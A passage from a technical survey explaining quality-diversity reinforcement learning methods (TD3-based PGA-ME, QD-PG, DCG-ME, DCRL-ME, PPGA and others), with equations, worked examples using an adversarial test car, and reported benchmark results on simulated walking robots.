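Suppose the adversarial car brakes at step 212 and causes a collision at step 220, which earns a reward of 10, while every other step earns 0. The critic first learns that the action at step 220 is worth 10. With γ = 0.99, its prediction for step 219 then moves towards 9.9, and so on back to the braking at step 212, which ends up worth about 9.2. If episodes without the braking rarely end in a crash, the critic now predicts more reward for braking than for driving on, eight steps before the collision.

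The full training target for a transition is

y = r + γ · min[ Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′) ], where a′ = π′(s′) + ε

Training pushes the policy towards actions with high predicted values, but some of those predictions are overestimates. These errors enter the targets for earlier steps and spread. TD3 therefore trains two critics from different random starting weights and uses the lower prediction in the target. If the reward r is 0, the discount factor is 0.99, and the critics predict 6 and 7.5, the target is 0.99 × 6 = 5.94.

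The noise ε is a small, bounded random change to the next action. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that it gives nearby actions similar values, so a single outlying prediction does less harm. The primes on Q and π mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which keep the target from fluctuating sharply during training.

To improve a policy with weights φ, TD3 uses the deterministic policy gradient:

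∇J(φ) = average over recorded states s of [ ∇π(s) · ∇ₐQ₁(s, a) ], at a = π(s)

The first factor is how much the action changes for a small change in the weights, and the second is how much the predicted reward changes for a small change in the action.

Suppose the adversarial car has a single weight φ = 0.5 and brakes with force a = φs, where s is the speed at which it is closing on the tested agent. In one recorded state, s = 2, so the car brakes with force 1, and the critic predicts that each extra unit of force would raise the reward by 4. In another, s = 4, so the force is 2, and the critic predicts that each extra unit would lower the reward by 1. Raising φ by one unit raises the force by s, so the two states contribute 2 × 4 = 8 and 4 × (−1) = −4. The average is 2, so φ should rise, and this calculation doesn't require running the simulator.

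### The PGA-ME loop

Nilsson and Cully (2021) combined TD3 with MAP-Elites in *Policy Gradient Assisted MAP-Elites*. Their algorithm, PGA-ME, repeats the steps below. The numbers are the settings that Faldor, Chalumeau and colleagues (2024) used in *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*.

1. Train the two critics for 3,000 steps on transitions from the replay buffer. Alongside them, train a separate policy called the greedy actor, which aims only for the highest predicted reward.
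2. Create 128 candidates by crossover. Each combines two random archive policies: θ′ = θ₁ + σ₁N(0, I) + σ₂(θ₂ − θ₁)N(0, 1), with σ₁ = 0.005 and σ₂ = 0.05.
3. Create 127 more by copying random archive policies and moving each copy 150 steps along the critic's gradient.
4. Add a copy of the greedy actor, for a total of 256 candidates.
5. Run each candidate for one episode, add its transitions to the buffer and offer it to the archive.

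The crossover formula adds a little noise to the first parent and shifts it a random distance along the line between the two parents. It does not use the objective, so it can search in any direction given by the existing policies.

The critic's target depends on the best action in the next state. Continuous actions can't be listed and compared, so TD3 trains a network, the greedy actor, to propose the best one. A policy from the archive would be a poor substitute because it may be the best among slow walkers but far from the best overall.

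In each round, the 127 gradient candidates take a total of 19,050 gradient steps without any simulation. At 100 episodes per gradient, the rate in CMA-MEGA (ES), the same number of steps would require 1.9 million episodes. This comparison overstates PGA-ME's advantage, because all its steps rely on the same critic and repeat the same errors, but the difference is still very large.

*Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022) tested the method on four simulated walking robots, with 20 runs of one million evaluations for each task. PGA-ME had the highest QD score on all four, whether the robots started in random or fixed positions. It outscored TD3 run on its own with an archive that passively stored the policies it tried, so reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce a diverse archive. PGA-ME's best policy was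 also better than TD3's on two of the robots and equally good on the other two.

Flageat and colleagues also found that the gradient candidates were essential only early in a run, when they located the high-scoring regions. After that, crossover could spread good policies across the archive by recombining them.

### QD-PG: a second critic for diversity

PGA-ME has a gradient for the objective but none for diversity, so it relies on crossover to find new behaviours by chance among some 20,000 weights. The QD-PG algorithm of Pierrot and colleagues replaces crossover with a diversity gradient. In each round, half of the candidates follow the objective gradient and half follow the diversity gradient. Each gradient has its own pair of critics.

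A critic needs a reward at every time step, so diversity has to be broken down into steps. QD-PG stores a short description ψ(s) of the states that policies have visited, such as the agent's position. The diversity reward at step t is the total distance from the current description to its J nearest stored neighbours:

r = Σⱼ ‖ψ(sₜ) − ψ(sⱼ)‖

If J = 2 and the nearest stored positions are 0.5 and 0.7 metres away, the reward for the step is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. Places stop being new once policies have visited them, so QD-PG recalculates these rewards each time it draws old transitions from the buffer.

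Pierrot and colleagues tested QD-PG on three tasks in which heading straight for the goal leads into a dead end. In the two mazes, the score is based on the negative distance to the exit. In the trap task, an ant must get around a wall before it can run forward. The table shows results from five runs per method, and higher values are better.

| Method | Point maze | Ant maze | Ant trap |
|---|---|---|---|
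| QD-PG | −24 | −1 | 1,540 |
| QD-PG, both rewards added together | −24 | −33 | 1,013 |
| Diversity gradient only | −36 | −59 | 1,014 |
| Objective gradient only | −128 | −59 | 1,139 |
| PGA-ME | −126 | −18 | 1,455 |

Adding the two rewards worked badly in the ant tasks, probably because they opposed each other and cancelled out. An even blend of the two gradients in ME-ES had the same problem. QD-PG also needed far fewer time steps than ME-ES, reaching the goal in the ant maze after 84 million compared with 24 billion.

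The weakness of QD-PG is that it only works well when policies that visit unusual states also behave unusually over the whole episode. It suits measures such as the agent's final position, because the agent's current position naturally describes each state. It works less well when the measure is the share of time each foot touches the ground. Pierrot and colleagues tried QD-PG on the walking tasks from the PGA-ME paper and struggled to find a suitable state description. When Flageat and colleagues ran it on those tasks, it failed to find diverse, high-scoring policies. A tester might have similar trouble with a measure such as impact speed, since a car that drives unusually fast throughout the episode won't necessarily crash at an unusual speed.

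### CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES): a critic for one gradient only

CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES), Tjanaka and colleagues' second variant of CMA-MEGA, avoids this problem by using the critic only for the objective and an evolution strategy for the measures. Each measure was the share of time one foot spent on the ground, which depends on the whole episode. Episodes could end early if the robot fell. If their length were fixed, the share would be a simple sum over time steps, which a critic could learn.

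Each iteration uses 200 evaluations: 100 perturbed copies of the search policy, the search policy itself, 98 branches and the greedy actor. The algorithm adds the recorded steps to the replay buffer, so even copies that never enter the archive can help train the critic.

In five runs on each of four walking robots, CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) and PGA-ME did not differ significantly in QD score on any robot. CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) scored significantly higher than the pure evolution-strategy version on two. Five runs can easily be too few to detect a real difference, and Tjanaka and colleagues thought that more runs would probably show PGA-ME ahead on two of the tasks. In some cases, PGA-ME also needed fewer evaluations to reach the same score. On a one-legged hopping robot, it reached a QD score of 1.5 million after 100,000 evaluations, while CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) needed 400,000.

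This was a surprise because CMA-MEGA with exact gradients had easily beaten a method modelled on PGA-ME on mathematical benchmarks. Tjanaka and colleagues explain that the problems are hard for different reasons. On the benchmarks, the hard part is reaching the outer parts of the archive, which measure gradients help with. On the walking tasks, every method filled almost the whole archive, since a robot can stand in place and lift its feet in any pattern, and the hard part was making each gait fast. PGA-ME focused almost entirely on speed, taking about 5 million gradient steps per run, compared with 5,000 for CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES).

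The result is therefore little evidence about tasks in which new behaviours are hard to find. If a tester can easily produce crashes at every speed and angle but few of them are severe, the walking results are a fair guide. Measure gradients could be worth estimating if whole types of crash are missing from the archive.

### When one critic pulls every policy the same way

PGA-ME works poorly when the highest-scoring behaviour is of no use to most of the archive. In *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy*, Faldor, Chalumeau and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that should learn to reach every point on a plane while using as little energy as possible. The measures are the robot's final coordinates and the objective is low energy use, so a robot that stands still scores best.

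The critic estimates only the objective, so it pushes every policy towards moving less. A policy that walks ten metres north is changed to walk seven, and eventually not to walk at all. The resulting candidates, which use half of the search budget, end up in the few cells around the starting point, where better policies already exist, so the archive rejects almost all of them.

Failure searches could have the same problem. If the objective is crash severity and fast head-on crashes are the most severe, the critic's gradients will turn a slow rear-end crash into a faster one. The faster crash may be more severe, but it no longer belongs in the slow cell, so it doesn't improve on the crash stored there.

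PGA-ME did well on the original walking tasks because its gradient was useful almost everywhere. The objective was mainly forward speed, and a robot can walk faster without changing how much it uses each foot.

### DCG-ME: a critic with a target

DCG-ME (Faldor et al., 2023) gives the critic a third input, a list d′ of target measure values. The critic Q(s, a | d′) then predicts the reward that will follow an action if the episode must also end with those measures. To improve an archive policy, DCG-ME sets d′ to the policy's own measures and follows the critic's gradient. The ten-metre walker should then learn to use less energy while still walking ten metres.

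The simplest definition would count the reward in full if the episode's measures d match the target exactly, and as zero otherwise. Exact matches almost never happen with continuous measures, and neural networks are poor at learning sudden jumps. DCG-ME therefore multiplies every reward by a similarity that falls off smoothly with distance:

S(d, d′) = exp( −‖d − d′‖ / L )

The length L controls how strict the match has to be, and Faldor and colleagues set it to 0.1. The rest of the training target is the same as in TD3, except that the critics and the actor also receive d′:

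y = S(d, d′) · r + γ · min[ Q₁′(s′, a′ | d′), Q₂′(s′, a′ | d′) ]

Suppose an adversarial car's measures are impact speed and angle of approach, each scaled between 0 and 1. An episode ends with measures (0.50, 0.40), and one of its steps earns a reward of 2. If the target is (0.56, 0.48), the differences are 0.06 and 0.08, so the distance is √(0.0036 + 0.0064) = 0.1. The similarity is exp(−1), or about 0.37, and the reward shrinks from 2 to 0.74. If the two critics predict 5 and 6 for the next step, the training target is 0.74 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.69. If the target measures are instead (0.80, 0.80), the distance is 0.5, the similarity is 0.007 and the reward shrinks to about 0.01.

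The match is fairly loose in practice. With two such measures and 1,024 cells, each cell is about 0.03 wide, so an episode that misses its target by one cell still keeps about 73% of its reward. The scaling also requires non-negative rewards, which all of these experiments had. A reward of −2 would shrink to almost zero when the episode missed its target, so missing would score higher than hitting. A tester whose objective includes penalties would first have to shift the rewards so that none were negative.

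The critic needs training examples of both hits and misses. In the first version of DCG-ME, the target for every ordinary candidate was the behaviour that the simulator had just recorded, so each of these episodes counted as a perfect hit. The misses came from the actor, which DCG-ME trains alongside the critic and which also takes a target as input. In every round, DCG-ME ran the actor for as many episodes as there were candidates, with targets drawn from the archive plus a little noise, and recorded how far its behaviour was from the target.

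Faldor and colleagues later took more of the targets from the candidates themselves. A crossover candidate still gets its own observed behaviour as the target, because a small random change to the weights can alter behaviour a great deal and the change was not aimed at any particular behaviour. A gradient candidate gets its parent's measures, since the gradient was meant to preserve them. If the candidate has drifted away from those measures, its transitions give the critic examples of missing the target. These misses become rarer as training improves, so the examples get harder over time without a hand-designed schedule.

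In their 2023 experiments on four locomotion tasks, Faldor and colleagues found that DCG-ME's QD score was 82% higher than PGA-ME's on average, but it was clearly higher on only two of the tasks, in which an ant has to reach every point on a plane. On a six-legged robot with the same goal and a two-legged robot that only has to walk forward, the QD scores were about the same, although DCG-ME covered more of the archive. This is expected for the forward-walking robot, since an ordinary critic already does well there. Faldor and colleagues suspected that the six-legged robot was harder to learn to control, with 18 outputs rather than the ant's eight.

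Without episodes from running the actor in the simulator, DCG-ME did worse on all three tasks with targets on a plane. On the two ant tasks, relabelling existing transitions with made-up targets recovered only part of the lost performance. The critic seems to learn more from episodes in which its own actor misses the target than from relabelled episodes of other policies.

By the end of a run, the actor can produce many of the archive's behaviours on demand. On the two ant tasks, its QD score nearly matched that of the whole archive, with 8.3 against 8.7 and 7.0 against 7.2 (in units of 100,000). It scored much lower than the archive on the other two tasks, with 0.96 against 6.5 for the six-legged robot and 5.2 against 9.8 for the two-legged one. Where the actor reproduces the archive well, a tester could ask a single adversarial agent for a particular kind of failure, including kinds that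 fall between the archive's cells, though Faldor and colleagues left that last use for future work.

There is also a theoretical problem, which Faldor and colleagues acknowledge. TD3 assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action, but the similarity depends on the whole episode. The same braking manoeuvre could earn 0.74 in one episode and 0.01 in another because of much later events. The critic can only learn an average over the episodes in its buffer. This average is least informative early in an episode, when many outcomes are still possible.

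### DCRL-ME: turning the actor into archive policies

Running the actor separately is wasteful because the archive can't store it. Archive policies take only the state as input, while the actor also takes a target. Faldor and colleagues' later algorithm, DCRL-ME, resolves this mismatch with simple algebra.

The first layer of the actor multiplies the state by a weight matrix W₁ and the target by another matrix W₂, then adds a bias b:

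sᵀW₁ + d′ᵀW₂ + b

For a fixed target, d′ᵀW₂ is constant, so it can be added to the bias. Suppose a unit in this layer has weights 2 and −1 for the target and a bias of 0.1. For the target (0.5, 0.4), the new bias is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7. Doing this for every unit in the first layer and leaving the other layers unchanged produces an ordinary policy. It has the same shape as those in the archive and acts just as the actor would with that target.

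In each round, DCRL-ME draws 64 random targets from the whole measure space and creates one such policy for each. These policies replace half of the gradient candidates, so a batch consists of 128 crossover candidates, 64 gradient candidates and 64 actor policies. Each actor policy can enter the archive, and its episode also provides a target and an observed behaviour for training the critic, so separate actor episodes are no longer necessary.

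This also lets the search aim at empty cells, which MAP-Elites cannot do. DCRL-ME can give the actor an empty cell's measures as a target and run it. The actor may miss, particularly if no policy has come close to that behaviour before, but the attempt takes only one episode.

Faldor and colleagues compared DCRL-ME with MAP-Elites, ME-ES, PGA-ME, QD-PG and DCG-ME on seven locomotion tasks. They ran each method 20 times per task, with one million evaluations per run. The tasks ran in Brax, a physics engine that can compute derivatives, although none of these methods uses them. In three tasks the robot has to reach every point on a plane using little energy, and in the other four it has to walk forward with different patterns of foot contact.

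| Task | Policy weights | DCRL-ME's QD score against DCG-ME | DCRL-ME's best policy against PGA-ME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, any direction | 21,512 | higher | equal or better |
| Ant with trap, any direction | 21,512 | higher | equal or better |
| Humanoid, any direction | 50,193 | higher | equal or better |
| Two-legged walker, forward | 19,718 | higher | equal or better |
| Half-cheetah, forward | 19,846 | higher | worse |
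| Ant, forward | 21,512 | similar | worse |
| Humanoid, forward | 50,193 | higher | equal or better |

No other method had a significantly higher QD score or coverage than DCRL-ME on any task. DCRL-ME's QD score was also significantly higher than PGA-ME's on every task except the forward-walking ant, and its archives were largely reproducible when Faldor and colleagues reran the policies.

PGA-ME still had the higher maximum score on the half-cheetah (a two-legged running robot) and the forward-walking ant. Faldor and colleagues don't explain why, but the same design choice is probably responsible. PGA-ME uses its greedy actor and nearly half of its candidates to seek the highest score, whereas DCRL-ME spreads its search across thousands of possible targets. A tester who mainly wants the most severe failure might therefore still prefer PGA-ME, unless that failure is the equivalent of standing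 still.

The experiments also suggest why DCRL-ME works. Its crossover step is identical to PGA-ME's but improved the archive more, presumably because it had better parents to combine. The policies from the actor seemed crucial on the two humanoid tasks, which had the largest networks. Replacing the actor with one that takes no target lowered the QD score on all seven tasks, even when the critic still received a target.

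The comparison left out both versions of CMA-MEGA, as well as MEMES, which had beaten PGA-ME on an ant task. Its tasks also all give a reward at every step. The critic would have much less to learn from if an adversarial agent earned a reward only when the tested agent crashed.

As Faldor and colleagues note, the approach also requires a differentiable policy and a state that contains everything relevant to what happens next. The second requirement could fail in agent testing. If the tested agent remembers earlier events and the adversarial agent can't observe that memory, the critic may receive the same input in two situations that lead to different outcomes.

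### Separate critics for separate networks

DCG-ME and DCRL-ME keep one shared critic and give it different targets. Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, took the opposite approach in June 2026. In their algorithm, SV-QD-RL, each candidate is a policy together with its own critic and its own replay memory. (They call this combination a branch, but it has nothing to do with the branches of CMA-MEGA.)

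Each policy also has a mask that switches off some of its hidden neurons. Different masks limit the policies in different ways, so the policies visit different states and their critics learn from different data. Two critics trained on the same reward can therefore lead to different policy changes. Zuo and colleagues expected varied behaviour to emerge from this without an explicit target.

The archive can admit a candidate because its behaviour is new, its score is higher, its share of active neurons is different, or its critic's predictions differ from those of its nearest neighbour in the archive. In each of 15 rounds, the algorithm selects up to ten promising candidates and trains each on its own memory for 20,000 TD3 steps.

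This gives up much of the original advantage of a critic, which was that policies could learn from one another's experience. Pierrot and colleagues had tried a separate diversity critic for each policy in QD-PG, but it failed. They thought this was because a policy might wait many rounds before its next update, and by then its critic's estimates of novelty would be out of date. SV-QD-RL is less prone to this problem because its critics predict the ordinary reward, which doesn't change as the archive fills.

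Zuo and colleagues tested SV-QD-RL on four walking and running robots, with five runs per method and a budget of one million time steps. The other studies used one million evaluations, a much larger budget because a single evaluation can last 1,000 time steps. On a shared grid of speed and foot contact, SV-QD-RL covered more cells than PGA-ME on all four robots. The difference was small on the half-cheetah (25.4% against 23.2%) and large on the two-legged walker (31.5% against 11.6%).

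The published QD scores are harder to trust. On the one-legged hopper, SV-QD-RL filled 406 cells with an average return of 1,718.6, which should add up to about 698,000, but the table gives a QD score of 362,000. QDAC, a competing method, filled 347 cells with a best return of 332.7, so its total could be at most about 115,000, but the table gives 203,000. PGA-ME also has exactly the same best return and the same average return on two robots, which looks like a copying error.

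In the most relevant test, on the hopper, all candidates shared one critic. The archive's average return fell from 1,718.6 to 429.1, a bigger drop than when any other component was removed, and coverage fell from 16.2% to 12.2%. Sharing a critic clearly hurt in this design, where the masks make the policies differ from the start. But the shared critic had no target input, and Zuo and colleagues did not compare their method with DCG-ME or DCRL-ME. A single critic with target inputs may still be better, especially for a tester who wants failures with particular measures.

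## Gradients from fresh rollouts: PPGA

A critic reduces the need for new simulations because it learns from old experience, but its gradient for a policy is only as good as its predictions about that policy's actions. On-policy methods instead run the policy itself, compute a gradient from the results and then discard the data, whereas off-policy methods such as TD3 learn from the recorded steps of any policy. *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) introduces PPGA, a quality-diversity algorithm built around a popular on-policy method called PPO.

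### The case for fresh episodes

On-policy learning would suit PGA-ME badly because PGA-ME improves 127 archive policies in every round, and each would need its own fresh episodes. CMA-MEGA and its descendants compute gradients at a single search policy, so one large batch of episodes can serve hundreds of branches. The core of Batra and colleagues' argument for PPGA is that PPO gives the gradient at the policy that generated the data, which is the only policy where this kind of search needs one.

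They also argue that PPO copes well with noise and with a changing target. The target changes because a behaviour that was worth finding in one round may be worth nothing in the next, once its cell is full. PPO limits how far any one batch can change the policy, which limits the damage from a misleading batch.

Their third argument is that PPO can improve its gradient estimate using all the data from a physics engine that simulates thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor. TD3 was not designed for that much data. In each round, PPGA evaluates 300 branches for ten episodes of up to 1,000 time steps, which could fill a typical TD3 replay buffer three times.

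Batra and colleagues also wanted to improve performance on hard tasks such as controlling a humanoid, where the best policies from earlier quality-diversity methods were much worse than those from ordinary reinforcement learning. This matters for testing because an archive of clumsy adversarial agents may miss failures that a competent agent would cause.

### How PPO computes a gradient

PPO, or proximal policy optimization, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The policy is random: in each state it gives a probability distribution over actions. A second network, the value function V(s), predicts the discounted reward that the policy will collect from state s onwards. PPO compares this prediction with what happened after each action, and the difference is the action's advantage:

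Â = (discounted reward that followed) − V(s)

In the earlier example, an adversarial car braked at step 212 and earned a reward of 10 for a collision eight steps later, which was worth about 9.2 at the time of braking. If V had predicted 3 in that state, braking has an advantage of 6.2. The policy gradient makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely:

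g = average over steps of [ ∇ log π(a|s) · Â ]

TD3 uses its critic to predict how a slightly different action would change the reward. PPO compares actions that the policy took, so errors in V tend to do less harm. But each of PPGA's parallel simulations runs for only 128 time steps per PPO iteration, and V has to estimate all the reward after that. A crash 500 steps after its cause can therefore influence the gradient only through V's predictions.

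Fresh data is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. The risk is that the policy changes so much that the batch no longer describes it. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probability and maximises the average of

min[ ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ]

Here clip() limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2. If training has made the braking 1.5 times as likely, its term in the objective is 1.2 × 6.2 = 7.44 instead of 1.5 × 6.2 = 9.3, and making the braking even more likely would not increase that term on this batch. If training has instead made a bad action 1.5 times as likely, and the action's advantage is −2, the minimum is 1.5 × (−2) = −3 rather than 1.2 × (−2) = −2.4. The full penalty applies, so later steps can correct the mistake.

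Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The negative average was due to one task, the half-cheetah.

### Turning a measure into a reward

PPO, like TD3, needs a reward at every time step, so it can't train directly on a measure such as the share of an episode that a foot spends on the ground. PPGA replaces this measure with a signal that is 1 at each step when the foot touches the ground and 0 otherwise. Batra and colleagues call such a signal a Markovian measure proxy. It depends only on the current state and should correlate positively with the true measure.

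The proxy is exact if every episode has the same length, but it can rank robots differently from the true measure if episodes end early. Suppose one robot walks for 1,000 steps with a foot on the ground for 400 of them, and another falls after 600 steps with the foot on the ground for 300. The first has the larger sum (400 against 300), but the second has the larger share (50% against 40%). Training on the proxy could teach the robot to stay upright longer instead of keeping the foot on the ground for a larger share of the episode.

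The share of time that an adversarial car spends in the tested agent's lane works as well as foot contact, but some measures of failure are harder to convert. For impact speed, the signal could be the car's speed at the moment of collision and 0 at every other step, but PPO could then raise the average by making crashes more frequent rather than faster. A car that crashes at 20 metres per second in half of its episodes has the same average as one that always crashes at 10. The smallest gap between two cars during an episode has no obvious per-step version.

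PPGA places each branch in the archive according to its true measures, so a bad proxy can't corrupt the archive. A bad proxy can still waste much of the search by sending branches in unhelpful directions. Batra and colleagues tested only foot contact, which is close to the ideal case for a proxy.

### One round of PPGA

PPGA combines the branching of CMA-MEGA with the soft archive of CMA-MAE. With k measures, each round goes as follows.

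1. Make k + 1 copies of the search policy, one for the objective and one for each measure. Give each copy its own value function.
2. Train each copy with PPO on its own reward for N₁ = 10 iterations. The copies train together as one large network, which adds little overhead.
3. Subtract the search policy's weights from those of each trained copy. Scale the k + 1 differences to length 1 and use them as gradients.
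4. Draw 300 lists of coefficients and create a branch from each, as in CMA-MEGA.
5. Run each branch for 10 episodes in parallel, average its objective and measures, and offer it to the archive. Rank the branches by archive improvement.
6. Shift and reshape the distribution of coefficients to favour the top-ranked branches, using a method called xNES in place of CMA-ES.
7. Use the centre of the new distribution as weights to combine the objective and the proxies into a single reward. Train the search policy on it with PPO for N₂ = 10 iterations.
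8. If nothing entered the archive, reset the distribution and restart from a random archive policy.

The differences in step 3 are not strictly gradients. A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, whereas ten PPO iterations make 320 small updates, and the best direction can change along the way. The difference between start and finish gives the net change from all these updates, which may be more useful for creating branches some distance from the starting point.

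Step 7 is the other main difference from CMA-MEGA, which moves its search policy once per round along a weighted sum of the gradients it already has. Those gradients were estimated at the old position, so CMA-MEGA can't safely reuse them for a second step. PPGA collects new data before each PPO iteration, so it can move the search policy much farther. Batra and colleagues call this walking the search policy.

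### An example with two measures

Suppose the adversarial car's policy has three weights, currently (1, 2, 0). The objective is crash severity, and the measures are impact speed and time in the tested agent's lane. After step 2, the three copies have these weights:

| Trained on | New weights | Difference | Scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | (1.3, 2.4, 0) | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
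| Impact speed | (1, 2, 0.2) | (0, 0, 0.2) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Time in lane | (0.4, 2, 0) | (−0.6, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |

The severity and lane gradients partly conflict, since one raises the first weight and the other lowers it. PPGA now draws coefficients for severity, speed and lane, in that order. Four of the resulting branches might do as follows. The threshold is the value a branch must currently beat to enter the soft archive in the cell where it lands.

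| Coefficients | Branch | Severity | Threshold | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1.6, 2.8, 0) | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| (0.5, 1, 0) | (1.3, 2.4, 1) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (0.5, 0, 1) | (0.3, 2.4, 0) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| (0, −1, 1) | (0, 2, −1) | 3 | 4 | none |

The most severe crash ranks only third because the archive already has a similar one. xNES moves the centre of the distribution towards the coefficients of the two best branches, say to (0.5, 0.6, 0.4). The search policy then trains for ten iterations on the reward

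0.5 × severity + 0.6 × speed signal + 0.4 × lane signal

This moves it towards faster crashes and more time in the tested agent's lane, where the archive has most room to improve, while still favouring severity. The signals need similar scales for this to work, because a speed in kilometres per hour would outweigh a lane signal that never exceeds 1.

### Why CMA-ES lost control of its step size

When Batra and colleagues used CMA-ES to adapt the coefficients, training consistently diverged. The step size, which sets the overall width of the distribution, went out of control. This puzzled them because CMA-ES should have been good at adapting so few coefficients, only three for a two-legged robot and five for the ant. *Challenges in High-dimensional Reinforcement Learning with Evolution Strategies* (Müller and Glasmachers, 2018) had found that noise can severely impair the family of optimisers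 that includes CMA-ES, and that they tolerate less noise as the number of dimensions grows, but the smallest control networks in that study had around 2,000 weights.

They suspected the way CMA-ES adjusts the step size. CMA-ES keeps an evolution path, a running record of how the centre of the distribution has moved over recent rounds. Random moves mostly cancel out, so a long path suggests that several moves went the same way and that larger steps would have been faster. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) describes the resulting rule: the step size grows if the path is longer than random selection would produce, and shrinks otherwise. In simplified form, it is

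σ ← σ · exp( κ(ℓ/ℓ₀ − 1) )

where ℓ is the length of the path, ℓ₀ is its expected length under random selection and κ sets the speed of adjustment. With κ = 0.3, a path 1.5 times the expected length for 20 rounds in a row multiplies the step size by e³, or about 20.

The growth stops once the distribution reaches a fixed target, but in PPGA the target keeps moving. As the search policy moves into faster crashes, even faster ones may remain the best way to improve the archive, so the evolution path can stay long for many rounds. This explanation is plausible, but Batra and colleagues did not test it separately, for instance by removing only the evolution path from CMA-ES. Müller and Glasmachers saw divergence under strong noise, but they also warned that this rule can shrink the step size too much and stop the search early.

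xNES belongs to a family that Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011) describe in *Natural Evolution Strategies*. These methods estimate how the average score would change if the centre and shape of the distribution changed, and then follow the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution. An ordinary gradient gives larger and larger updates as the distribution narrows. Wierstra and colleagues showed that it can therefore overshoot an optimum that it has almost reached.

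*The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) describes xNES as a principled alternative to CMA-ES that doesn't use evolution paths. xNES widens the distribution if the best samples in the current batch lie unusually far from the centre, and narrows it if they lie unusually close. A run of similar moves in earlier rounds has no direct effect on the width. The computation xNES needs grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, but this hardly matters with five coefficients.

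With xNES, PPGA trained stably on all four robots. However, the step size of xNES also appeared to explode when Batra and colleagues combined it with gradients from TD3.

### Results on four walking robots

Batra and colleagues tested PPGA in Brax on an ant, a half-cheetah, a two-legged walker and a humanoid, with four runs per robot. The objective rewarded moving forward, staying stable and using little energy. They compared PPGA with PGA-ME, QD-PG, a soft-archive version of CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES), and a variant of CMA-MAE that scales to large networks.

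PPGA had the highest QD score and the best single policy on all four robots, but when Batra and colleagues reran the archived policies, it kept its lead in QD score on only two. Its lead was largest on the humanoid, where it scored more than four times as high as any competitor on both measures. Its coverage was similar to that of the other methods except on the ant, where it was lower. When the archive grew to 50 by 50 cells, PPGA maintained its performance on the two-legged robots and the half-cheetah, though its coverage fell slightly.

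Batra and colleagues attribute the weak coverage on the ant to a loss of randomness in PPO's actions. PPO tends to make actions less random during training because consistent actions earn more, but a policy that tries fewer actions reveals less about new behaviours. Resetting the randomness in each round can prevent this, and they did so for the walker and the half-cheetah but not for the ant or the humanoid. This can't be the whole explanation, since the humanoid's archive filled well without the reset. The ant also has four measures and 10,000 cells, so PPGA has far more cells to fill.

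"Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges that PPGA uses simulation less efficiently than off-policy methods. PPGA uses each PPO batch for one short round of updates, then needs new data. Its speed advantage therefore depends on a simulator that can run thousands of episodes at once, which many commercial driving simulators and game engines cannot do.

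### Which parts matter

Two tests on the humanoid show what the measures contribute. In the first, PPGA ran without them and followed only the objective's gradient, both to create branches and to move the search policy. Its best policy scored 9,653, almost the same as full PPGA's 9,677, but coverage fell from 98.67% to 32.06% and the QD score from 359,000 to 82,400. The second test ran ordinary PPO and stored the policies it passed through during training. The best of these scored 9,651, so PPGA's variety did not lower its peak performance. Ordinary PPO clearly produced very little variety, but the published figures for its archive can't be right, because the coverage is less than one cell of the 10 by 10 grid and the QD score of 3,300 is lower than the score of its best policy.

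Performance dropped sharply when Batra and colleagues replaced the search policy's walk with CMA-MEGA's single step. They think the single step often left the search policy too close to its previous position, so its new branches fell into cells that it had just filled. Those branches yielded little improvement, which could make the algorithm leave a good region too early.

They also varied the number of PPO iterations, again with four runs each.

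| N₁ (gradients) | N₂ (walking) | Result on the humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | standard setting |
| 5 | 10 | same performance, most consistent runs |
| 10 | 5 | lower coverage, large differences between runs |
| 1 | 1 | slightly over half the standard performance |

A tester with a slow simulator should therefore cut the iterations for estimating gradients before those for walking.

Batra and colleagues also replaced PPO with TD3 throughout. This version, TD3GA, found no high-scoring policies on the humanoid. It filled the whole archive, but they attributed this to an exploding step size that scattered erratic policies across the cells by chance. They took the result as evidence that PPO suits this kind of search and that other reinforcement learning methods may not.

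However, the test put TD3 at a disadvantage. TD3GA kept PPGA's setting of 10. For PPO this means 10 iterations with 32 updates each, but for TD3 it means 10 training steps, only half of which update the policy. DCRL-ME, which also uses TD3, trains its critics for 3,000 steps per round. TD3GA's larger batches made up for some of this, but it could easily have failed because of too little training rather than because of off-policy learning itself. Batra and colleagues left other versions of TD3GA for future work.

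### A population that repels itself

An October 2026 method uses PPO and per-step proxies without an archive, branches or xNES. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) train a small population of policies together and reward each for behaving differently from the others. (Nikolaidis is an author of both this paper and the PPGA paper.) Their algorithm, RePPO, starts from this objective for policies with quality f and measures b:

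S = Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) · exp( −‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ² )

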